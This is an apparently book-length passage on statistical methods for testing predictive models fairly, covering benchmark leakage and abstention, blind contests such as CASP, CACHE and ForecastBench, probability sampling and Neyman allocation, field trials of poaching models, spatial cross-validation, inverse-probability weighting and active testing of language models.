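*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, discusses a system tested on questions whose answers were already known. Its Brier score was 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of its search results. A leaked answer can cut the score on a question from about 0.11 to almost zero, so leaks on 3 percent of the questions would account for the whole difference. The review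 concludes that such claims of equality with superforecasters have not yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leakage or chance.

### Models that skip hard cases

A model that can abstain chooses which cases it is tested on, much as the company did by drilling only its best blocks. For example, two models might face 100 cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. Model A answers all of them, with an average Brier score of 0.04 on the easy cases and 0.24 on the hard ones. Model B answers only the easy cases and scores 0.06, but it would score 0.27 on the hard ones if it had to answer them. Some scoring rules rank Model B above Model A, even though it is worse on both kinds of case.

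| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the cases each model answered | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Forced forecast on every case | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Default forecast of 50 percent for skipped cases | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| Default to a crowd forecast that scores 0.10 on the hard cases | 0.120 | 0.076 |

A default of 50 percent is fairly safe, because Model B could have entered 50 percent itself. Using a crowd forecast as the default is riskier, because it credits Model B with other people's skill. The organisers should announce the default before anyone submits predictions.

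Evaluators can also report performance against the share of cases answered. Each model ranks its answers by confidence, and the evaluator computes the score for the most confident 20 percent, 40 percent and so on up to all of them. If both models are most confident on the easy cases, Model A leads by 0.04 to 0.06 at 60 percent and by 0.120 to 0.144 when all answers are counted. This method suits models that will pass hard cases to a person, because it shows how accuracy falls as the model answers more cases. The evaluator has to publish the whole curve or fix the share in advance so that a developer can't choose the share that makes its model look best.

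Abstention made a large difference to the rankings in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Two bots had average scores high enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 questions and the other 137. Metaculus ranked bots by total score rather than average, which put them 41st and 21st. Metaculus notes that they may have been lucky on the few questions they answered.

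The total is the sum of a bot's peer scores, which compare each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The average peer score is zero by definition, and a skipped question also counts as zero. Skipping therefore lowers a strong bot's total, but it helps a weak bot on any question where it would have done worse than average.

### Who picks the cases in a blind contest

Blind contests differ in who picks the cases, which determines what their rankings mean. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins every two years since 1994, and its organisers pick the cases. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories send the organisers structures they have worked out but not yet published. The organisers release only each protein's sequence, contestants submit predicted shapes,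 and independent assessors judge the results blindly.

*Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 research groups from 15 countries suggested 103 structures for the latest round. Contestants could not steer the test towards easy proteins, so CASP can compare methods on the same targets. But the targets are proteins that laboratories chose to study, managed to solve and agreed to share. They are therefore not a random sample, and a method's score might differ on proteins whose structures are hard to determine by experiment.

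In the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments (CACHE), teams search a catalogue of compounds for ones that bind to a given protein. The catalogue is far too large to test in full, so each team nominates compounds for the organisers to test. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a round on part of a coronavirus protein. Each of the 23 teams could nominate up to 100 compounds, and the supplier was able to make 1,739 of them, between 41 and 99 per team.

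The organisers put all 1,739 compounds through the same first test, and further tests narrowed them to 28 confirmed hits from nine teams. They also tried to crystallize the protein with each one, whichever team had nominated it, which identified three more hits. The overall hit rate was 1.8 percent.

With so few hits, luck strongly affects the ranking. If the 23 teams had been equally good, about seven of them would still have had none of the 28 hits by chance. Fourteen had none, so there were probably real differences between teams, although compounds from the same team can resemble each other and succeed or fail together. The order of individual teams is much less certain. *Structure-based discovery of inhibitors of Mac1 domain of nonstructural protein-3 of SARS-CoV-2*, a paper by one of the teams, reports one hit among 83 compounds. The 95 percent confidence interval for that hit rate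 runs from nearly zero to about 6.5 percent, yet Herasymenko and colleagues place the team's method in the top four.

A team could probably also have improved its hit rate by choosing compounds similar to known ones. The organisers asked for compounds with a new chemical structure, and more than 85 percent of the nominated compounds were new in this sense, but 27 of the 28 hits shared a core structure with published compounds. Nobody knows how many compounds in the catalogue bind to the protein, so the contest can't measure what share of them any team found.

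The organisers added a fairer comparison by asking the teams to predict which of all 1,739 compounds were active. A team that used only physics-based methods did clearly better than the rest, including the team that had found the most hits with its own nominations. However, each team's score was an average over the compounds it predicted to be active, so, like a hit rate, it could reward a team for naming only its safest few. The 1,739 compounds also came from the teams' own models, so success on them may not carry over to the whole catalogue.

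### A forecasting benchmark with unanswered questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies the same approach to language models. It uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are due. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from public data, such as economic statistics. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The organisers draw 500 questions ten days before forecasts are due but release them only on the due date, and teams have until midnight to submit. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later, start scoring after 14 days, and add a model to the main ranking after 50.

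Every model has to answer every question. Karger and colleagues describe a rule that replaces missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50 percent on data questions. They admit that some people may find the crowd default too generous, but they did not want to favour teams that copied forecasts from market websites. They report that the top models answered everything, so the default did not affect them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis, describes a stricter rule that gives missing forecasts 50 percent and limits the leaderboard to models that answer at least 95 percent of the questions.

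In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others). These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

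Using questions whose answers aren't known yet prevents the outcome from leaking to a model, but the model can still copy someone else's forecast. On the main leaderboard, models can see a recent market price for each market question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that copying the price would have scored about 71 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale for market questions in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

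Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found none that clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The test was hard because it used market prices from the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the prices given to the models.

The Metaculus tournament compares bots with people more directly, because bots and professional forecasters answered the same 99 questions and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The best bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points below the professionals' combined forecast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above.

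## Drawing the cases to check

Even with sealed predictions and blinded checkers, a fair test needs a probability sample, in which every case in the target population has a known chance above zero of being selected, and the model must not make the draw. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023), on maps made by machine learning, explains that collecting such a sample separately from the model's training lets analysts estimate accuracy without assuming anything about the model or where its training data came from. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) calls this approach the foundation of current international guidelines for assessing map accuracy.

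The model's scores may still influence each block's chance of being drilled, as in the weighted lottery described earlier, if the mining company records those chances and uses a random-number generator to pick the blocks. But the company can't set any chance to zero, because no later correction can account for blocks that could never have been picked. If 1,000 blocks lie under a lake and can't be drilled, the company should remove them from the target population and limit its claim to the other 9,000.

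The draw should also be hard to manipulate. Once the company has deposited its predictions, it can give a numbered list of blocks to an auditor, who seeds the random-number generator with a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of the next day's public lottery. The plan also needs a rule for blocks that the crew can't reach. If the crew swaps swampy blocks for dry ones nearby, the swampy blocks never get checked and the model's errors there stay hidden. Reporting unreachable blocks as missing outcomes is safer.

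### Four designs

A simple random sample gives all 10,000 blocks the same chance of being drilled. The analyst can compute every measure without weights, and can test a rival model on the same holes because no model influenced where they were drilled. But few of the holes land in flagged blocks, only about 10 out of 200 on the company's second property.

A stratified sample avoids this. The company groups the blocks by score and draws a separate random sample within each group, or stratum, so it can decide how many holes each group gets. The analyst must then weight the results, because blocks in different groups have different chances of being selected.

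The company can also drill some holes for discovery and others for measurement, as in the earlier split of 80 chosen holes and 20 random ones. It should draw the random set from all the blocks, including the best prospects. Otherwise the random holes represent only the blocks that remain once the best prospects are removed. If a randomly drawn block is one the company already wanted to drill, a single hole serves both purposes. This design suits a company that won't let statisticians help choose its best targets, but a small random set supports only weak conclusions. Even if none of the 20 random holes hit ore, up to 14 percent of the blocks could still hold some.

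A comparison arm tests whether the model beats existing practice, which is what a buyer is most likely to ask. The model and the company's geologists each nominate 100 blocks, and the crew drills all of them in random order without knowing who nominated which. A block that both nominated counts toward both hit rates. This design is the easiest to get managers to approve, because every block drilled was nominated as promising. It compares the two hit rates fairly, but it can't measure sensitivity, because the crew doesn't drill the blocks that neither nominated.

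### How many checks each group should get

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of checks among strata. Each stratum gets checks in proportion to N × S, where N is its number of cases and S is the standard deviation of the outcome among them. For a yes-or-no outcome that is positive in a share p of the stratum's cases, S is √(p(1 − p)).

On the second property, 60 percent of flagged blocks and 7.4 percent of the others hold ore. N × S is 500 × 0.490, or 245, for the flagged blocks and 9,500 × 0.261, or 2,482, for the rest. The flagged blocks account for 9 percent of the total, so if the company can afford 200 holes, it should drill 18 in flagged blocks and 182 in the others. The unflagged blocks get more holes because an error of one percentage point in their ore rate amounts to 95 blocks, compared with only 5 for the flagged blocks. A prospector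 trying to find ore would instead drill mostly in the flagged blocks.

If checks cost different amounts, the company divides each stratum's N × S by the square root of its cost per check. Suppose a hole in an unflagged block costs four times as much because there are no roads. A programme of 200 holes would then split into 33 and 167, so even a large difference in cost changes the split only moderately.

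Neyman's rule gives the most precise estimate of a population average or total, such as accuracy or the amount of ore on the property. The best split for sensitivity is instead about 37 and 163, and the best for the hit rate is all 200 holes in flagged blocks. The table compares four ways to use 200 holes. The last three columns give the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) in percentage points. The stratified rows assume correct weighting, and the first row uses no weights.

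| Holes in flagged and unflagged blocks | Expected ore strikes | Hit rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 10 and 190) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Neyman allocation (18 and 182) | 24 | 11 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Even split (100 and 100) | 67 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Prospector's split (182 and 18) | 111 | 3 | 18 | 5.8 |

The Neyman allocation barely improves on a simple random sample for accuracy. For most companies the even split looks better, because it measures the hit rate and sensitivity fairly well and finds nearly three times as much ore. The prospector's split finds the most ore but is risky as a test. About a quarter of the time, none of its 18 unflagged holes would hit ore, and the model would appear to have missed nothing when it had missed 70 percent of the ore blocks.

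The rule is also partly circular, because S depends on ore rates that the company is trying to learn. A rough guess of those rates or a small pilot sample is usually enough, because splits close to the best one give nearly the same precision.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company drills 190 random unflagged blocks and finds no ore. If a share p of unflagged blocks held ore, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^190. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.6 percent, which is the upper 95 percent limit. When no check finds ore, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

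A limit of 1.6 percent means the model could have missed ore in about 150 of the 9,500 blocks. If the flagged blocks hold 300 ore blocks, the company can say only that the model's sensitivity is probably at least 67 percent. To support a claim of at least 95 percent, it would need roughly 1,600 holes, all without ore. If one of the 190 holes had struck ore, the limit would have risen to about 2.5 percent, or some 235 missed blocks.

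When some unflagged holes hit ore, as they did on the second property, the company needs a margin of error instead of an upper limit. With 182 unflagged holes, the estimate of 700 missed ore blocks has a 95 percent margin of about 360 either way. Halving that margin takes about four times as many holes, or roughly 700 holes. The number of holes needed depends little on the size of the property unless the company drills a large share of it, so a property of a million blocks with the same ore rates would need about as many holes for the same precision in percentage points.

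### Sending rangers to low-risk ground

Some of the fullest field tests of this kind come from wildlife parks, where models predict where poachers will set wire snares. In an early test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas, both chosen because the model predicted attacks there. They did not patrol any low-risk areas for comparison. *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues) reports 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around the same areas. That average was probably low partly because the researchers had picked areas that rangers had seldom patrolled. Nineteen of the 25 signs were of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, rather than of poaching itself.

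A larger test followed in the same park. Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, describe how they listed every possible patrol area of 3 by 3 km that lay near a ranger post and had an ordinary patrol history. Of these 544 areas, the model rated 50 as high-risk, meaning that it predicted snares in at least half of the area's nine squares, and the other 494 as low-risk. The researchers selected 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas that did not overlap, with at most two per ranger post. They do not mention a random draw. They hid the risk classes from the rangers, who walked about 452 km in these areas over five months. (The shorter paper gives the same results but calls it an eight-month test.)

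Rangers made 15 snare finds over 130 km walked in the high-risk areas and 4 over 322 km in the low-risk areas. Gholami and colleagues report twelve times as many finds per kilometre in the high-risk areas, but that figure comes from dividing two rounded rates, 0.12 and 0.01. The unrounded rates give a ratio of about nine.

Even the figure of nine is uncertain, because the finds were concentrated in a few places. Rangers found snares in 2 of the 5 high-risk areas and 3 of the 22 low-risk ones. If the risk classes were unrelated to snaring, chance would put at least two of the five areas with snares in the high-risk group about 22 percent of the time. The raw counts also overstate the share of snares in high-risk areas. These areas produced 79 percent of the finds, but they made up 19 percent of the test areas and only 9 percent of all 544. Scaling up the average finds per area to the full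 list gives about 150 finds in high-risk areas and 90 in low-risk ones, which lowers the high-risk share to 63 percent.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports further tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Both used areas with few past patrols, each classed as high-, medium- or low-risk. The rangers again did not know the risk levels. In Srepok, the researchers ranked blocks of 3 by 3 km by predicted risk and took five each from the top, middle and bottom fifths. They made the final choice using the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads, so this was not a probability sample either. The table combines the two Murchison trials and shows the first Srepok trial. Each grid cell is one square kilometre.

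| Park and predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching signs | Kilometres walked per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison, high | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 |
| Murchison, medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 |
| Murchison, low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 |
| Srepok, high | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 |
| Srepok, low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 |

In Murchison, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in the others, although nobody had told them the risk classes. The researchers take this as a sign that the model agrees with the rangers' own judgement. It also weakens the test, because rangers who walk further in a cell are more likely to find a snare there. Per kilometre walked, they found slightly more cells with snares in the medium-risk class than in the high-risk class. Dividing by distance probably overcorrects, because each cell counts only once however many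 snares it holds, so the true difference between the classes is likely to lie between the per-cell and per-kilometre results. Hiding the predictions doesn't equalize effort when checkers have their own idea of where to look, so the plan also has to fix the distance walked in each cell.

The Srepok result is more convincing because rangers put in similar effort everywhere. In the second trial there, they found signs of poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and again found none in the low-risk areas. This evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* that rangers can confidently spend less time in low-risk areas. Finding no signs in 36 low-risk cells is compatible with a true rate of up to 8 percent, and the limit should be higher because the cells came from only five blocks and neighbouring cells tend to resemble each other.

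The researchers also mention that Srepok rangers removed over a thousand snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between risk classes, because the number of rangers in the sanctuary had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, and *Stay Ahead of Poachers* warns that such changes can distort comparisons with past averages.

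### Testing molecules that the model ranks low

Drug researchers use docking programs to estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein. They usually make and test only the molecules with the best scores, so they don't learn how the hit rate changes further down the list. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* (2019), Lyu and colleagues scored 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on the surface of some brain cells. They then made 549 molecules from twelve bands across the range of scores and put them all through the same laboratory test. They typically chose 35 to 40 molecules per band, with more from the best bands.

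The hit rate was 22 to 26 percent in the best bands, about 12 percent in the middle, and zero among the 106 molecules in the worst three bands. This is much stronger evidence that the scores predict binding than a 24 percent hit rate in the top bands alone would be, since a useless score could produce that rate if a quarter of all molecules bound. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a later study of another protein, also found higher hit rates at better scores, although it cautions that one of its two screens tested only 34 molecules.

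The design also let Lyu and colleagues estimate how many molecules in the whole library bind to the receptor. They multiplied the number of molecules at each score by the hit rate there and got about 453,000, with a 95 percent range of 188,000 to 1,035,000. The estimate and its range depend on treating the hit rate as zero for most of the library, which scored below the lowest band and so had no chance of selection. None of the 106 molecules tested at nearby scores was a hit, but that can't rule out a rate of almost 3 percent. A rate of 1 percent in just half of the library would add about 690,000 molecules. The true rate may be far lower, but only tests in that part of the library could establish that. The researchers acknowledge that a higher rate there would have raised their total.

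The study also compared two ways of choosing which molecules to test. From the 1,000 best-ranked groups of similar molecules, people chose 124 by eye and another 114 were chosen by score alone. Both sets had a hit rate of about 24 percent, so comparing hit rates alone would have missed that the people's picks tended to bind more strongly. Of the hits people chose, 44 percent bound at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 27 percent of the hits chosen by score alone.

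### Checking a map at random places

Scientists who map forests, soils or air pollution usually train a model on measurements from scattered sites and then predict values everywhere else. They often test the map with cross-validation. They split the measured sites into parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each part has been used as the test.

Testing on a random subset of the existing sites gives misleading results when the sites are clustered. Suppose the mining company had drilled all its holes in ten clusters. A randomly chosen test hole would nearly always have a training hole close by, and nearby rock tends to be similar, so the model would look accurate. But most of the property lies in the gaps between clusters, where prediction is harder. Test locations drawn at random from the whole property cover the gaps in proportion to their area,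 so they measure the accuracy of the whole map.

A common remedy is spatial cross-validation, which leaves out whole regions so that test sites lie far from training sites. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a finding that random cross-validation can be up to 40 percent more optimistic than spatial cross-validation. But the spatial estimate can be too pessimistic, because leaving out whole regions can make the test harder than the real task. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found clear benefits from spatial methods in its simulations of model testing, but its researchers say those results may not carry over to the accuracy of maps.

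In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) compared testing at random locations with random and spatial cross-validation. They used a simulated map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, so they knew the true value everywhere. They placed the training sites in four ways: at random, with some areas left out, in clusters, and entirely outside part of the mapped region. They repeated the exercise 100 times. Testing at random locations gave unbiased results under all four arrangements. Random cross-validation understated the errors when sites were clustered, while spatial cross-validation generally overstated them unless the clustering was strong.

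For maps without a random test sample, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend a method they call prediction-domain adaptive evaluation. The version they tested measures how far each place on the map lies from its nearest training site, then splits the data so that test sites lie at similar distances from the sites used for training. The split is close to random cross-validation when sites are evenly spread and closer to spatial cross-validation when they are clustered. The method gave reliable results in three of the four arrangements. When the model had to predict for a new region, the method overestimated the map's accuracy because conditions there were unlike any in the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise researchers to limit both the map and the accuracy claim to conditions that the training data cover.

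Measured sites can differ from the rest of a map in more than distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose target-weighted cross-validation, which weights each test result so that the weighted test sites match the whole map in distance and in other features, such as population density. To get test cases at long distances as well as short ones, they remove all training sites within a varying radius of each test site. In their simulations, each with 200 sites, this method and a variant that estimates the weights differently were the only cross-validation methods that stayed nearly unbiased whether sites were placed randomly, in clusters or preferentially. Matching distance alone worked only for clustered sites.

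Another test of the method used nitrogen dioxide data from Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2 percent of the country. Pollution varies more in cities and is harder to predict there. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15 to 35 percent lower than the other estimates, so ordinary cross-validation seems to have made the map look worse than it was. Nobody knows the true error for the whole country, so this case can't confirm the correction as the simulations can.

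The weighting greatly reduced precision. A few rural stations had to represent most of the country, so the 503 stations carried only as much information as about 63 equally weighted ones. A random sample of about that size might have been as precise, and it would not have required choosing the right features for weighting. Brenning and Suesse also point out that weighting fails when some conditions on the map have no stations, because there is then nothing to weight.

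### The cost of checking unpromising cases

Random checks can look like a waste of money when they require drilling 182 holes in ground that the model rejected, and in medicine they can do harm when they require an invasive test on a patient who is probably healthy. This is a serious objection, and the answer depends on how expensive or harmful the check is and how important the claim is.

Checking unpromising cases often wastes less effort than it seems to. In the first Srepok trial, rangers walked 84 km in low-risk areas and found nothing. If they had walked that distance in high-risk areas, they might have found poaching in about 11 more cells, based on their success rate there. But the low-risk patrols helped test whether the model could distinguish safe areas from dangerous ones. In the larger Queen Elizabeth test, rangers patrolled the test areas alongside their normal patrols, which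 limited the loss of protection elsewhere. Unpromising cases can also contain most of what people are looking for, as the unflagged blocks on the company's second property do.

A lottery can keep harm low too, because it needs to select only some of the low-risk cases. In the study of lung scans described earlier, 74 patients with normal or nearly normal scans never had angiography. A lottery that selected one in four of them would have meant about 18 more procedures. Those results would have given a rough estimate for all 74 patients in place of an assumption. Patients can consent to the lottery, and researchers can lower the chance of selection for those at higher risk from the procedure. If the procedure would be dangerous for some patients, researchers should leave them out of the lottery and not claim that the results apply to them. Where even a small lottery is unacceptable, following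 patients over time may reveal most of the missed disease, though less reliably than the invasive test.

Leaving low-risk cases unchecked can also be harmful. Doctors learned how many cancers the usual PSA cut-off misses because the prostate trial described earlier included planned biopsies for men below the cut-off too. Tax authorities accept a similar trade-off when they audit some returns at random.

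If the company only wants to know how often its flagged blocks hold ore, and will make no claim about the rest, it can draw its random sample from the 500 flagged blocks. If it drilled 100 of them, it would find ore in about 60 and know the hit rate to within about 9 percentage points. It would not have to drill any unpromising blocks, but it could not say how much of the ore the model finds.

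## Correcting the estimate when selection probabilities are known

A company that chose its drill sites by lottery knows each block's chance of selection and can use it to remove the bias from its results. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving each checked block a weight of one divided by its selection probability. A block with a 2 percent chance of selection counts as 50 blocks, because on average the lottery picks one in every 50 such blocks.

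Statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Let N be the number of cases in the target population and π the selection probability of a case. As before, R is 1 for a checked case and 0 for any other. Then

estimated mean loss = (1/N) × sum of (R × loss / π)

The sum covers all N cases, but unchecked cases add nothing to it, so the analyst needs outcomes only for the checked ones.

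This estimate is unbiased. If the lottery were repeated many times, R for any one case would be 1 in a share π of the lotteries and 0 in the others, so R/π would average π × (1/π), or 1. Each case therefore contributes its own loss on average, and the sum averages to the true total. The bias in the naive estimate came from the covariance between R and the loss. R/π has the same average for every case, so its covariance with the loss is zero on average. This holds for any model and any rock, provided the selection probabilities are correct and all above zero.

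### Repairing the drilling example

On the company's second property, the selection probability was 1 for the 500 flagged blocks and 0.02 for the other 9,500. Each flagged hole therefore counts once and each unflagged hole counts 50 times.

| | Weight | Holes with ore | Ore blocks they stand for | Holes without ore | Barren blocks they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
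| Unflagged | 50 | 14 | 700 | 176 | 8,800 |
| Total | | 314 | 1,000 | 376 | 9,000 |

The weighted counts give a sensitivity of 300/1,000, or 30 percent, and a specificity of 8,800/9,000, or 97.8 percent. Both match the true values, whereas the naive estimates were 95.5 and 46.8 percent. The weighted accuracy is 91 percent, which is also the true value, compared with a naive estimate of 69 percent.

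The analyst can also use the weights to check the fieldwork, because they should add up to roughly the size of the target population, here 500 + 190 × 50 = 10,000. If the crew had reached only 150 of the 190 unflagged sites, the weights would add up to 8,000, and the analyst would know that some outcomes were missing.

The same weights work for any other model, because they depend only on how the company chose which blocks to drill. The rival model also flagged 500 blocks, but the company's model had left 350 of those unflagged. About 7 of the 350 would be among the random holes, and 3 or 4 of the 7 would hit ore. Counting each of these 7 holes 50 times brings the rival's hit rate down from about 80 percent to near the true 60 percent. Seven holes are too few for a precise figure, but the estimate is no longer biased in the rival's favour.

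### The price of large weights

The corrected figures match the true values exactly only because 14 of the random holes hit ore, the expected number. With 10 hits, the estimated sensitivity would have been 37.5 percent, and with 18 it would have been 25 percent.

With 190 random holes, the estimate of 700 missed ore blocks has a 95 percent margin of error of about 350, close to the earlier figure for 182 holes. Sensitivity is 300 divided by the sum of 300 and the number of missed blocks, so its 95 percent interval runs from 300/1,350 to 300/650, or from 22 to 46 percent. An analyst who ignored the weights would have reported an interval of about 93 to 98 percent, which is much narrower and far from the true sensitivity.

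Specificity is far more certain, between 97.7 and 97.9 percent, because an error of 350 blocks is small compared with the 8,800 barren ones. Accuracy is known to within about 3.5 percentage points. About 250 randomly placed holes would have measured accuracy as precisely as these 690, because 500 of the 690 are in flagged blocks, which make up only a twentieth of the property.

The weighted sensitivity is also slightly biased, because a ratio of two totals can be biased even when each total is unbiased. Over many repeated lotteries, it would average about 31 percent instead of 30. The bias shrinks as the number of checks grows, and here it is tiny compared with the margin of error.

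### Active testing

Weights remove bias whatever the selection probabilities are, so the company can choose the probabilities that make the estimate most precise. In an ideal case, one hole would be enough. The model's predictions are wrong for 900 of the 10,000 blocks. If the company could draw one block at random from those 900, its selection probability would be 1/900, and the weighted estimate would be (1/10,000) × 900 = 0.09, which is the true mean loss, whichever block it drew.

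Nobody can do this, because finding the 900 blocks requires knowing the outcomes the test is meant to measure. But the example shows that the best selection probabilities are proportional to the loss. Active testing, the lottery weighted by expected loss described earlier, uses a surrogate model to predict where the loss will be high. Kossen and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. Freeze the model under test and train a surrogate to predict the same outcomes, for example on the original training data.
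2. For every unchecked case, use the surrogate to calculate the expected loss of the model under test. For a yes-or-no prediction, this can be the surrogate's probability that the prediction is wrong.
3. Turn the expected losses into probabilities that add up to 1, with a minimum value so that no case has almost no chance.
4. Draw one case with these probabilities, check it, and record both its loss and the probability of drawing it.
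5. Retrain the surrogate with the new outcome, if that is affordable, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the model predicts an amount, such as the grade of ore, the expected squared error is the squared difference between its prediction and the surrogate's, plus the surrogate's uncertainty about the outcome. The procedure therefore favours blocks where the two models disagree or the surrogate is unsure.

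Simple inverse-probability weights do not quite fit this procedure, because the probabilities change after every draw and the crew never drills the same block twice. Kossen and colleagues use a correction called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had developed for training data. For M checks from a pool of N cases, the estimate is

estimated mean loss = (1/M) × sum of (v × loss)

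where the weight of the case drawn at step m is

v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here q is the probability of drawing that case at step m. Just before the draw, N − m + 1 cases remain, so a uniform draw would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). The second square bracket would then be zero, the weight would be 1, and LURE would reduce to an ordinary average. A case that was more likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling gets a weight below 1, and a less likely case gets a weight above 1.

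Suppose the company checks 200 of 10,000 blocks, and the first block drawn had a probability of 0.0004, four times the uniform value. The first bracket is 9,800/9,999, or about 0.98, and the second is 0.25 − 1, or −0.75. The weight is therefore 1 + 0.98 × (−0.75), or about 0.27. If the block's probability had been half the uniform value, its weight would have been about 1.98.

The first bracket accounts for drawing without replacement. It shrinks the adjustment for cases drawn early in a long series. When the company checks every block (M = N), the bracket is zero, so all the weights are 1 and the estimate equals the true mean loss of the pool. The estimate is unbiased even though the surrogate learns from earlier outcomes, because the company fixes each probability before the draw it applies to.

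The first experiments with this method used small models. On one simulated problem, five actively chosen labels gave an estimate as stable as 40 random ones did. For image classifiers trained on two fairly easy datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. For CIFAR-100, which has more categories, it needed about half as many as random sampling.

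The choice of surrogate made a large difference. When Kossen and colleagues trained a standard neural network on only 250 images and sampled according to its own uncertainty, the estimate was less precise than with uniform sampling. A model's own confidence is little help in finding cases where it is confidently wrong. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a simpler kind of model built from decision trees. The forest was no more accurate than the network, but it made different mistakes, so it could identify such cases.

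Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that LURE has a weakness in long series of checks. The first draws rely on a surrogate that has learned little, and their weights stay fixed even after the surrogate improves. They propose dropping the weights and averaging the surrogate's expected loss over every case in the pool. This can work well with few labels, especially when individual outcomes are noisy. But any systematic error in the surrogate then biases the estimate, which is the main problem that weighting protects against.

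### Testing language models with fewer labels

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used much less computation by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and using it as the surrogate without ever updating it. When the surrogates and the models under test were all versions of Llama 2, this method cut the median squared error by 32 percent compared with random sampling, on average over four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

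Averaging the surrogate's expected losses usually did worse in this setting, as expected when the surrogate is crude. A crude surrogate makes the LURE estimate less precise but does not bias it.

One combination of models failed on a set of film reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. They inspected the 45 reviews where the tested model had the highest losses and found that 75 percent were mislabeled. A wrong label on an easy review produces a high loss where the surrogate predicts a low one, so the review has a small selection probability and a large weight. Removing the reviews with very high losses solved the problem, but an evaluator can't safely do this in general, because some high losses are real mistakes by the model.

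Berrada and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the error from a single run, which is all an evaluator normally has. They resample the weighted losses many times and measure how much the average varies. Intervals meant to contain the true size of the error 95 percent of the time did so 88 percent of the time overall, and around 94 percent of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. The results are encouraging, but the method has no theoretical guarantee because the losses from successive draws depend on one another.

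In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE to models that write out their answers instead of classifying. Neither of their two versions beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks, which they attribute to the weights on individual questions. A question that is easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model gets a small selection probability and therefore a large weight, and a few such questions can dominate the estimate.

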